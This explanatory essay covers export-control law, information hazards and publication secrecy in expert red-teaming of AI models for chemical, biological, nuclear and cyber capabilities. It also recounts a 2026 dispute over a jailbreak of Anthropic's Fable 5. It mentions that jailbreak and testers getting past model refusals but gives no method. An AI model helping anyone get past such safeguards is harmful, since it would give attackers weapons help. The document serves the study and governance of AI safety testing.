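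In the United States, the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls arms, and the Energy Department oversees nuclear weapons information. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not regulate anything that the State Department alone controls. An assessor who wants to share a fact therefore has to work out which department controls it, which can require an expert.

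### When talking to a colleague is an export

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it needs no licence if the technology could go to that country without one. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, lists ways to release technology in its *Deemed Export* guidance, including letting someone read plans, talking or writing to them, and training them on controlled equipment.

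"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the Commerce Department's control list, which covers certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and production equipment. A lecture on how viruses enter cells can be given to anyone, but sharing an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin in quantity is probably restricted.

The EAR exclude published information, which anyone can get without restriction from journals, libraries, open conferences or websites. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. This second exclusion doesn't cover controlled information that someone gives the researchers at the start.

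AI testing fits these exclusions badly. Test builders keep questions secret so that they don't end up in models' training data, and developers ask testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. A secret question based on textbook facts still contains only published information. But a question about why an unpublished production method fails is neither published nor intended for publication, so keeping it secret takes it outside the exclusions.

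American citizens also may not knowingly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, even by giving information they could otherwise share freely. An honest assessor who knows who her client is should have no trouble following this rule.

### Weapons data and weapons help

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "technical data", the unpublished information needed to design, make, use or repair items on a munitions list. The list includes chemical and biological warfare agents and many explosives. The regulations don't cover general principles taught in schools and universities.

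ITAR is stricter about nationality than the EAR. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. A chemist born in Iran who now holds only French citizenship is treated as French under the EAR, but as both French and Iranian under ITAR, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Iran.

ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research applies only to accredited American universities, so an AI company or a nonprofit can't rely on it, and university staff can't always rely on it either. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, after he let Chinese and Iranian graduate students see technical data from an Air Force drone project. He got four years in prison.

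The regulations also control "defence services", which means helping a foreign person to design, make or use a weapon. An expert who marks a model's answers could be providing such a service. If an American munitions engineer tells a French developer exactly what its model got wrong about a warhead, he has arguably taught the developer something about warheads, even though he wants the model to refuse such questions. It would be safer to report only that the answer was wrong and how serious the error was.

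### Nuclear secrets that nobody classified

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (such as plutonium) or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Information that fits this definition is restricted even if nobody has marked it as classified, and lawyers call it "born secret".

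In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, and the government classified their work. The exercise was an early attempt to measure what a determined outsider could do with open information, which is the baseline that AI testers now need.

Whether the law can bind a private citizen in this way is less certain. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written without access to secrets. The government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. Still, disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help another country can bring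 ten years in prison.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what produced the data, so a chatbot's answer could presumably qualify, though no court appears to have decided this. An uncleared assessor can't get much help from a cleared one, because Energy Department policy tells people with clearances not to comment on whether classified information in public sources is correct. Red teaming in a secret environment, as NNSA did with Claude, avoids the problem for cleared staff but doesn't help uncleared assessors.

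### Britain and the European Union

Britain restricts sending listed technology abroad, including by email, but it has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule. A chemist in Manchester can usually explain an unpublished method to an Indian colleague there without an export licence. She needs one if she knows, or the government has warned her, that the information is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the country. Similar rules cover technical assistance, such as training or advice. The controls exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work aimed at new knowledge rather than a practical goal.

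Britain checks some foreign researchers before they arrive. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many who come to work in sensitive subjects to get a certificate, but it exempts several nationalities, including Americans and EU citizens.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also treats electronic transmission as an export. Under it, providers need authorisation to give technical assistance with listed items if the authorities have told them that the items may be for weapons of mass destruction. A provider who already knows this must tell the authorities. The rule can apply inside the EU if the person receiving help is visiting temporarily from outside it.

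British terrorism law may be a bigger worry for a freelance tester than export law. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A tester with a contract and a written test plan is much better placed to show such an excuse than a hobbyist who has saved chatbot answers about explosives.

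### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control systems built to generate, deliver or command "intrusion software", and know-how for developing it. Intrusion software evades a computer's defences to take or change data, or to make the computer run someone else's instructions. The controls don't cover finished intrusion software on its own.

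Security researchers objected when BIS proposed a strict American version in 2015, because finding and reporting flaws depends on sending this kind of know-how across borders. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology shared to respond to cyber incidents or to report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it (vulnerability disclosure). The American rules took effect in 2022 with a licence exception that permits most cybersecurity exports to most countries. The exception is narrower for countries such as China and Russia, and it doesn't apply if the sender has reason to know the recipient will attack systems without permission.

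If a British tester finds that a model has discovered a flaw in a widely used program, she can tell the program's maintainers, since that is vulnerability disclosure. Telling the AI developer fits the definition less well, because the developer can change the model but can't fix the program. The American exception would probably cover most such exchanges between London and San Francisco anyway.

How the controls apply to the test equipment is less clear. A general-purpose model isn't specially designed to produce intrusion software. The software around it might be, if testers built it so that an agent could write exploits, deliver them and control the machines it had broken into. A firm should take legal advice before sending such a package to a foreign partner, even if the targets are all simulated.

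### Is using a model an export?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

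A jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both sides' versions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

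The legal basis was also weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners worldwide. The essay also questions whether a user who gets a reply to a question has received the model's technology at all. The user never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. BIS has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release.

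*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, says that opinions from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend control to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

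Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. A skilled person can do that with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, since distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

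One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a week later that the government had lifted the controls, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to rule. In November BIS formally scrapped a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS's new rule deals with remote access to advanced chips and leaves open whether using a model is an export.

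### What the limits meant for foreign assessors

The British AI Security Institute helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It counted as a foreign person under the June order, because that term includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. The order also risked keeping Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, and Rozenshtein notes that they may include some of the people needed to fix the problem.

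Testing firms in the United States had to check more than who logged in to a model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's own software could cause a deemed export by passing a foreign employee's request to the model. For example, a Canadian employee in Boston could have caused one by starting an automated biology test.

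On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of American organisations, along with their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. For the next four days a French biologist could use Mythos 5 without a licence at a listed American organisation, but not at an unlisted nonprofit or in Paris, so access under the order had little to do with whether a person was trustworthy.

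British access to new models shrank again in September, this time without any published order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not explained why. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

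In October the administration dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister. The informal request seems to have restricted British testing for about as long as the June order did, and it left no obvious decision to challenge in court. A foreign institute can plan around a licence rule more easily than around a phone call from the White House to its supplier, because it can apply for a licence.

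### A test question written in California

A postdoctoral researcher from India, working in California on a temporary visa, can write a biology question for an AI test from her own knowledge and show it to American colleagues, because the deemed-export rule covers technology that goes to a foreign person. She can also use anything published. If an American colleague gives her an unpublished, controlled method to make the question harder, that is a release, and her employer needs a licence if exporting the method to India would require one. Her employer may already have checked, because the petition for some work visas requires it to certify whether she will need a licence, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. Taking the controlled method to Delhi on her laptop would be an ordinary export.

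It is less clear whether her university's fundamental research exclusion covers the question. If she wrote it for a public test, it probably does. If a developer paid for it and she agreed never to publish it, it probably doesn't. It is also unclear when combining many published facts into one well-chosen question creates something new enough to control. Her employer could reduce the legal risk by choosing a harmless proxy task, which would also make the test safer in other ways.

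### A model that prints weapons data

Suppose next that an American company's model gives a foreign assessor a detailed answer that looks like controlled weapons data. If the answer contains only published information, neither the Commerce Department's rules on releasing information nor the State Department's (ITAR) apply. If it contains unpublished technical data on a listed weapon, the company would ordinarily need a licence to share it with her. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that ITAR, unlike the Commerce rules, would take into account every citizenship she has ever held.

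Commentators disagree about whether a model's output can be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks it arguably can, because the EAR define technology as information and don't require a human author. Harvard Law Review accepts that an answer on a user's screen has been released to that user, but stresses that answers the model hasn't yet written have not been released. On that view, the government could control particular dangerous answers without controlling all use of the model.

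Information is controlled only if it is necessary for making the item, and a wrong procedure isn't. Someone must therefore judge whether a model's answer would work before anyone can say whether showing it to a foreign assessor was an export, and the assessor may have been recruited because she can make that judgment. It also isn't obvious whether the exporter would be the developer, the firm that ran the test or an American colleague who typed the question.

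A developer can avoid many export-control problems by getting a licence before testing starts, or by having American staff read the most sensitive answers first. Neither works for Restricted Data, which a company can't share under an ordinary export licence. If an answer might contain it, the assessor should stop, avoid copying or emailing it, and report it through a channel agreed in advance.

### Results sent from London to San Francisco

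The British institute's reports to American developers should usually be the easiest case. A score, or a finding that the model helped beginners with one stage of a task, doesn't reveal how to make a weapon. If a report does contain listed technology, emailing it to the developer is an export under British law, but a general licence covers most dual-use transfers to the United States without a separate application, except for some sensitive items. The weapons end-use rules shouldn't apply, because the institute has no reason to think the developer is building a weapon.

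The Commerce Department's export rules generally cover anything located in the United States, wherever it came from. If a British scientist's report to an American developer includes an unpublished controlled method, the developer may need a licence to show it to a Chinese engineer on its own safety team. Sending an annotated copy back to London could also count as an export under these rules.

The legal status of transcripts is even less clear. They contain text produced by an American company's model, so a British institute that passed them to a partner in Singapore might be re-exporting American technology. That depends on the same unsettled question of whether the model's output was controlled technology when it first appeared in London. The institute could send everyone the scores and a short explanation, and send the transcripts only to the developer, without working details that the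 developer doesn't need to fix the problem.

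## Information hazards and work that cannot be published

Export law allows an assessor to publish much of what she learns from testing a model, but she may still choose to withhold some of it. For example, a list of the points at which beginners go wrong could help the developer improve its safeguards, but it could also help beginners avoid those mistakes.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information may be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a data hazard), or a general idea that a skilled person could work out alone (an idea hazard). Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which comes from pointing out something already public. For example, a tester might report that one freely downloadable model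 answers weapons questions better than all the others. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing the models, but the report saves an attacker the work.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied the idea to biology, where they think security specialists increasingly worry more about information than about materials. They argue that the danger of a fact depends partly on who might use it. Publishing an easily discovered fact gives little to a few sophisticated attackers, who probably know it already, but it may help a large number of unskilled attackers, many of whom would never have found it alone. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to find is the most hazardous, and it may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result.

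### Four reasons to keep something back

People often use "sensitive" to cover information hazards, government secrets, trade secrets and export-controlled technology, but the reasons for restricting them differ.

| Kind of information | Harm that the restriction is meant to prevent | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Someone uses it to hurt people | Whoever holds it | A list of the steps at which beginners fail |
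| Classified | Damage to national security | A government | Intelligence about a terrorist plot |
| Proprietary | A competitor gains an advantage | The company that owns it | How a developer trained its model |
| Export-controlled | Foreign weapons or military use | A government, through licences | An unpublished method for making a listed toxin |

One document can belong in every row, but publication affects the rows differently. US export rules generally stop applying to a method once a journal has published it, and a published trade secret is no longer secret. An information hazard, however, remains hazardous after publication and may get worse as more people notice it.

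A developer that withholds information should say whether it is doing so to protect the public or its own commercial interests. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard, which weakens a firm's competitive position. A company that hides its training methods from rivals has a good commercial reason, but it shouldn't present this as protecting the public.

### What testers keep back

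Testers keep their questions secret partly so that models aren't trained on them. This reason applies as much to a question about a harmless protein as to one about a toxin.

The most serious failures are harder to publish. If a model gives a tester a working answer to a dangerous question, quoting it would give every reader the same help. Describing how the tester got past the model's refusals is also risky, but only until the developer fixes that weakness. With an open-weight model, the developer may not be able to fix it, because people keep their own copies.

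An expert's report can be more dangerous than the answers it discusses. If a procedure contains three errors, a specialist's corrections could turn it from a poor guide into a good one. Those corrections may be the hardest piece that Lewis and colleagues worry about. Testers also withhold detailed attack pathways, which set out the steps of a plot and how an attacker might get around the difficult ones. Bostrom observes that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

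Developers also withhold information that no attacker could use. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing. In one of Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. That threshold is impossible to reach if the maximum score is 100%. Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

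Ho and Berg accept that the rubric might be hazardous, but they doubt that this explains why companies omit the range of scores, who did the red teaming, or how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. As far as they knew in June 2025, four of the eight companies had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

### Sharing part of a result

Testers who use harmless proxy tasks don't produce dangerous details that they would then have to withhold. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing to NIST for SecureBio, recommended that evaluators build secure environments for testing dangerous abilities, or use proxies where this isn't possible, as with some laboratory experiments. But testers must explain why a proxy is a good stand-in, and a full explanation may require describing what is hard about the dangerous task. The explanation can then need as much protection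 as the dangerous test would have.

Another method is to give each detail only to the people who need it. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an essay on risks from sharing biological information, note that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of disclosure while avoiding most of the risk. In AI testing, that person might be the engineer who runs the developer's safeguards. But an expert consulted for *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even if it was shared on a need-to-know basis. Dividing the work can also make the assessment worse, because ten chemists who each see one step of a plan can mark their own steps accurately but cannot say whether the whole plan would succeed.

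Test builders can publish some of their questions and hold back the rest. If they assign questions to the two sets at random and a model scores 85% on the public set but 60% on the hidden one, the model has probably seen the public questions, or something very like them, in training. Agreements not to store test data, like those OpenAI made with some evaluators of GPT-5, help keep the hidden questions out of training data.

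A summary score is much safer to publish than a transcript and lets readers compare models, but it can mislead them. In a ten-step plan where nearly everybody fails one step, a model scores 90% whether it gets only that hard step wrong or only an easy one. The model that misses an easy step is much more dangerous, because an attacker could look that step up elsewhere. A developer could reveal the difference by reporting how many hard steps a model got right, without naming the steps.

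RAND's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, offers a procedure for deciding what to cut from a report. Before a project starts, researchers fill in a form that typically takes under 30 minutes. They complete a longer one within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first, and repeat both at the end. They rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from one to five. A project that scores three for likelihood and two for consequences can go ahead, but the researchers publish the results without the methods or the sensitive data.

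RAND's staff also warn against trusting the scores too much. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of disaster can fall into the same band, but for an attack that would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second means 10,000. Bioweapons assessors deal with probabilities like these, so the scores are least reliable in the cases that matter most.

Starting early is probably the most useful part of the procedure. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. The dispute drew in governments, the World Health Organization and much of the influenza field, and both papers were published the next year anyway. As Lewis and colleagues observe, when people argue publicly about whether to release a finding, everyone, including attackers, learns which finding to look for.

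### Whether secrecy works

The argument for secrecy starts from the claim that would-be attackers learn from published science, and some have. RAND's paper describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The programme never produced the large-scale attack he wanted, so his case is weak evidence that reading the literature is enough to carry one out.

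Withholding information from a report is useful only if attackers couldn't easily find it elsewhere. If a released model gives a dangerous answer to anyone who asks, deleting that answer from the report protects very little, and the priority should be to fix or withdraw the model. Secrecy does more good when the answer came from an unreleased model or one without safeguards, or when an expert has corrected it. Withholding the most effective question also does more good, because a beginner may not know what to ask.

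Attempts at secrecy must not reveal more than they hide. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Openness can send the same signal. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva protocols' public rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and started its own programme. Suddenly removing a report from a website reveals much more than a routine rule against ever publishing answer keys, which should reveal little.

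The last condition is that secrecy hurts attackers more than defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise, and arranged with the journal to publish without the genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence left few laboratories able to work on a treatment or check the result. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

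The mousepox study is a better case for caution. In 2001 Australian scientists published the finding that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Some experts think the paper helped by prompting work on smallpox drugs. But Lewis and colleagues would set a higher bar for publishing here than in the botulinum case, because the worst outcome was a catastrophe for civilisation rather than a new terror weapon. They also think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Withholding a result also leaves open the option of publishing it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

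Even if withholding evidence is justified, outsiders can't check what they never see. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than trust the companies' biological evaluations, even those from the companies that had shared the most. They suggest that outside evaluators might deserve more trust, since a worrying result means extra safety work for the developer. But if those evaluators publish nothing, the public has to trust them instead.

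The objection is strong against secret methods and conclusions and fairly weak against secret questions. Readers don't need the answer key to judge an evaluation if they know how the testers chose the questions, how many there were, who marked the answers and how often the markers disagreed. For the remaining details, they need to know that somebody with no stake in the product saw the evidence, who that person was, and whether they agreed with the conclusion. (Whether even well-described tests predict real attacks is a separate dispute.)

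### The end of CAISI's public reports

CAISI used to do some of this checking in public. In 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out an executive order President Trump had signed the week before. The order asked companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

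This account came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together. Nothing in these accounts suggests that CAISI had published anything dangerous, so concern about information hazards may have had little to do with the halt.

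Earlier, in May, the Commerce Department removed its page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department didn't immediately explain why. Hindustan Times later reported that the White House had ordered the removal while officials finished the executive order. The page gave the terms of a partnership that the companies and the government had already announced, so it is hard to see the page as an information hazard.

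The halt may have been meant to be temporary, but ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre was still not publishing in November, even though the administration had finished its framework for testing models by the beginning of August. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to ABC News's specific questions about the centre in November.

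In a separate, better-documented letter written on 3 August, five Democratic senators complained about the government's restrictions on access to advanced models, which they called a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI could use the same format for its reports, publishing its methods and conclusions and putting the dangerous details in an annex for people with clearances.

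The testing rules are now secret as well as the results. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

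ABC News contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data. The comparison is only partly fair because, unlike crash data, a transcript about pathogens might help someone cause an outbreak. But it does hold for the testing framework, since a government could publish the standard a model must meet without publishing the test questions.

CAISI kept testing models internally after the halt. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing new or told the developers privately, and its scientists get no public credit either way.

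### What confidential work costs an academic

Universities judge their scientists largely by what they publish, so secrecy hurts academics more than government scientists, who are paid whether or not their reports come out. When OpenAI recruited its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised that membership wouldn't stop anyone from publishing their own research, but warned that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements or could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI said it had published many findings from earlier red teaming in system cards and blog posts, but the company decided which ones.

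Being unable to publish hardly matters to a professor who gives ten hours a year. For a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract, six months of restricted work takes up a quarter of the time she has to write the papers that will get her the next job, and it earns her no citations. A doctoral student has an even bigger problem, because examiners have to read a thesis and universities normally put it in a library. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists choose not to publish, although funders also ask scientists to take dual-use risks seriously. A scientist who follows the funder's advice may therefore hurt her chances of promotion.

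Disputes over who owns an expert's work can arise years later. In the 1980s a Stanford University researcher visited the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a laboratory technique. He had already agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford, but he signed a visitor's confidentiality agreement that assigned Cetus any inventions arising from his visit. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought part of Cetus's business, over patents on an HIV test. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled against Stanford. An academic who signs an AI developer's standard form could create a similar conflict over a rubric or test software, so she should show the form to her university before signing it.

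A confidentiality agreement can also limit an expert's later work. If she writes a public biology test, she may find it hard to prove that she took nothing from the confidential one she worked on. OpenAI's promise about members' own research doesn't define the boundary between that research and the project. Dated notes of her ideas from before the project would help, as would a clause listing the topics she already works on.

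An expert's reputation may suffer as well. Bostrom describes how able academics avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear that working on them will suggest poor judgement. Some biologists may have the same fear about working on AI catastrophe. A company can also announce that outside experts tested its model, while the experts can't say publicly that they had reservations.

Cryptography provides a well-known first-hand account of secret science. Around 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics made the same discoveries independently, began publishing them in 1976 and later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. GCHQ revealed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis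 died. In a history he wrote for the agency in 1987, Ellis accepted the secrecy. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first because their work becomes valuable by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know little about it.

Weapons scientists have found ways to earn respect without publishing. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory from the 1980s, described designers whose standing depended heavily on word of mouth and on the nuclear tests they had worked on. This works well among colleagues who share the secrets, but a university hiring committee doesn't have access to what those colleagues know.

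Scientists also seem to accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer less money. Developers that forbid publication should therefore probably expect to pay more. All this evidence is indirect, because it comes from full-time staff in secret or commercial work, whereas a professor who tests a chatbot for 40 hours can still publish her other research. It doesn't show how much restricted AI testing harms an academic career. A survey of the more than 50 people who tested GPT-4 would be a cheap way to start finding out.

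### Making restricted work count

Experts who help build a test can often publish the method without the questions. SecureBio did this with its Virology Capabilities Test, describing in a paper how experts wrote and checked the questions and how well people and models scored. Contributors get a paper that others can cite. Ho and Berg judged the test more informative about real biological risk than two other widely used tests, which they could not have done if its method had not been described. Publishing the method works better for test building than for red teaming, where the method may be little more than a clever conversation.

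Developers can credit testers by name in system cards. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, adding that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans. A promotion committee learns very little from a list of names, so a sentence on what each person did would be more useful. Credit should be optional, because some experts may not want foreign spies to learn that they have seen a model's most dangerous answers. Bostrom also describes this kind of hazard, in which knowing too much makes a person a target.

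Internal peer review could show that secret work is good. Under RAND's procedure, leaders can call in a review board with outside experts when a hazard is new or severe, but RAND makes the final decision. A reviewer on such a board could also write an unclassified letter about the quality of the work. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses trials of early-stage peer review, in which research is reviewed before it is done. Early review would suit AI testing because a scientist could show a committee that experts had approved her study design even if the results stayed secret.

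Delayed release works well in cybersecurity, where researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A biological hazard doesn't become safe to publish after a fixed period, and Lewis and colleagues point out that it can grow if a necessary technique is about to become much cheaper. A contract for biology work should therefore set a date for reviewing the secrecy rather than ending it. This would still be better than indefinite secrecy, because the company would have to justify continuing it and the scientist wouldn't have to ask for permission to publish.

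Funded leave would compensate people for lost time. Six months of a new American postdoctoral researcher's stipend would cost a developer about $30,500 at the 2024 rate. This would cover her living expenses but leave a gap in her publications, so extending her contract by six months would probably help her more.

Britain's AI Security Institute offers a partial solution for scientists willing to leave their universities. In its advertisement for a virologist, it asks for someone who can work within classified constraints and make sound trade-offs between openness and security, but it also offers opportunities to publish. A scientist who spent two years there could return to a university with some papers, though her best work might remain unpublished.

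Promotion rules are the hardest to change, since each university sets its own, but there are precedents for crediting confidential work. Britain's national assessment of university research in 2021 accepted confidential reports written for outside bodies, and Google DeepMind would accept classified reports in place of publications from its chemist. A university could do the same by asking a colleague with access to read the work and describe its quality. It shouldn't give credit for work that no independent person has read, because secrecy could then hide a researcher's weak work as easily as it can hide a weak evaluation.

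## Turning expert knowledge into automated tests

A biologist can spend a week questioning one model, and the developer may have trained another by the time she has written up her findings. Developers and institutes therefore try to turn her knowledge into a test that a computer can run and mark overnight on every new version. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that UK AISI committed to automated tests early because it often gets only a short time with a model before release.

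### From a worry to a score

Suppose a process chemist, who spends her working life moving reactions from flasks to factory vessels, worries that a chatbot could help someone do the same with a toxic chemical. She has never trained a model, and the engineer she works with has never run a reaction. They could divide the work like this:

| Step | Domain expert | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describes the attacker's training, money and helpers | Says which models and tools that attacker could get |
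| Hardest step | Names the point where such people usually fail | Works out whether a computer-run test can reach that point |
| Proxy task | Picks a harmless product that is difficult in the same way | Checks that models attempt the task instead of refusing |
| Question writing | Writes up failures she has seen and what caused them | Sets the format and tries drafts on existing models |
| Second review | Another chemist answers the questions and challenges the answer key | Hides names from both sides and removes questions that a web search answers |
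| Rubric | Lists what a good answer contains and which mistakes would ruin the batch | Rewrites the list as instructions that a program can follow |
| Expert baseline | Chemists new to the questions sit the test | Gives people and models comparable tools and time |
| Automated marking | Marks a sample by hand | Has a program mark everything |
| Checking the marker | Rules on the answers where she and the program disagree | Measures the agreement and revises the instructions |
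| Interpretation | Says what the score would mean for the attacker | Reports the number of runs, the refusals and the margin of error |

If any of the first three steps is wrong, the other seven are pointless. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording that connects a test to its threat model. The sample describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, and assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for them. If so, a model that gives PhD-level advice on technique in plain language is worrying, and questions about failed virology experiments are a sensible way to test for that ability. The sample also discloses that the questions don't specifically include pathogens that have been used as weapons.

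For her proxy task, the chemist might choose a dye that comes out well in a flask but overheats and turns brown in a large vessel. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. A model that can diagnose twenty problems of this kind probably has some of the knowledge she is worried about. The proxy is imperfect because spilled dye doesn't injure anyone, so the test leaves out the difficulty of protecting oneself while making a poison.

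### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the best-known test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) says 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says 68 experts contributed more than 500 draft questions, of which 322 were kept.

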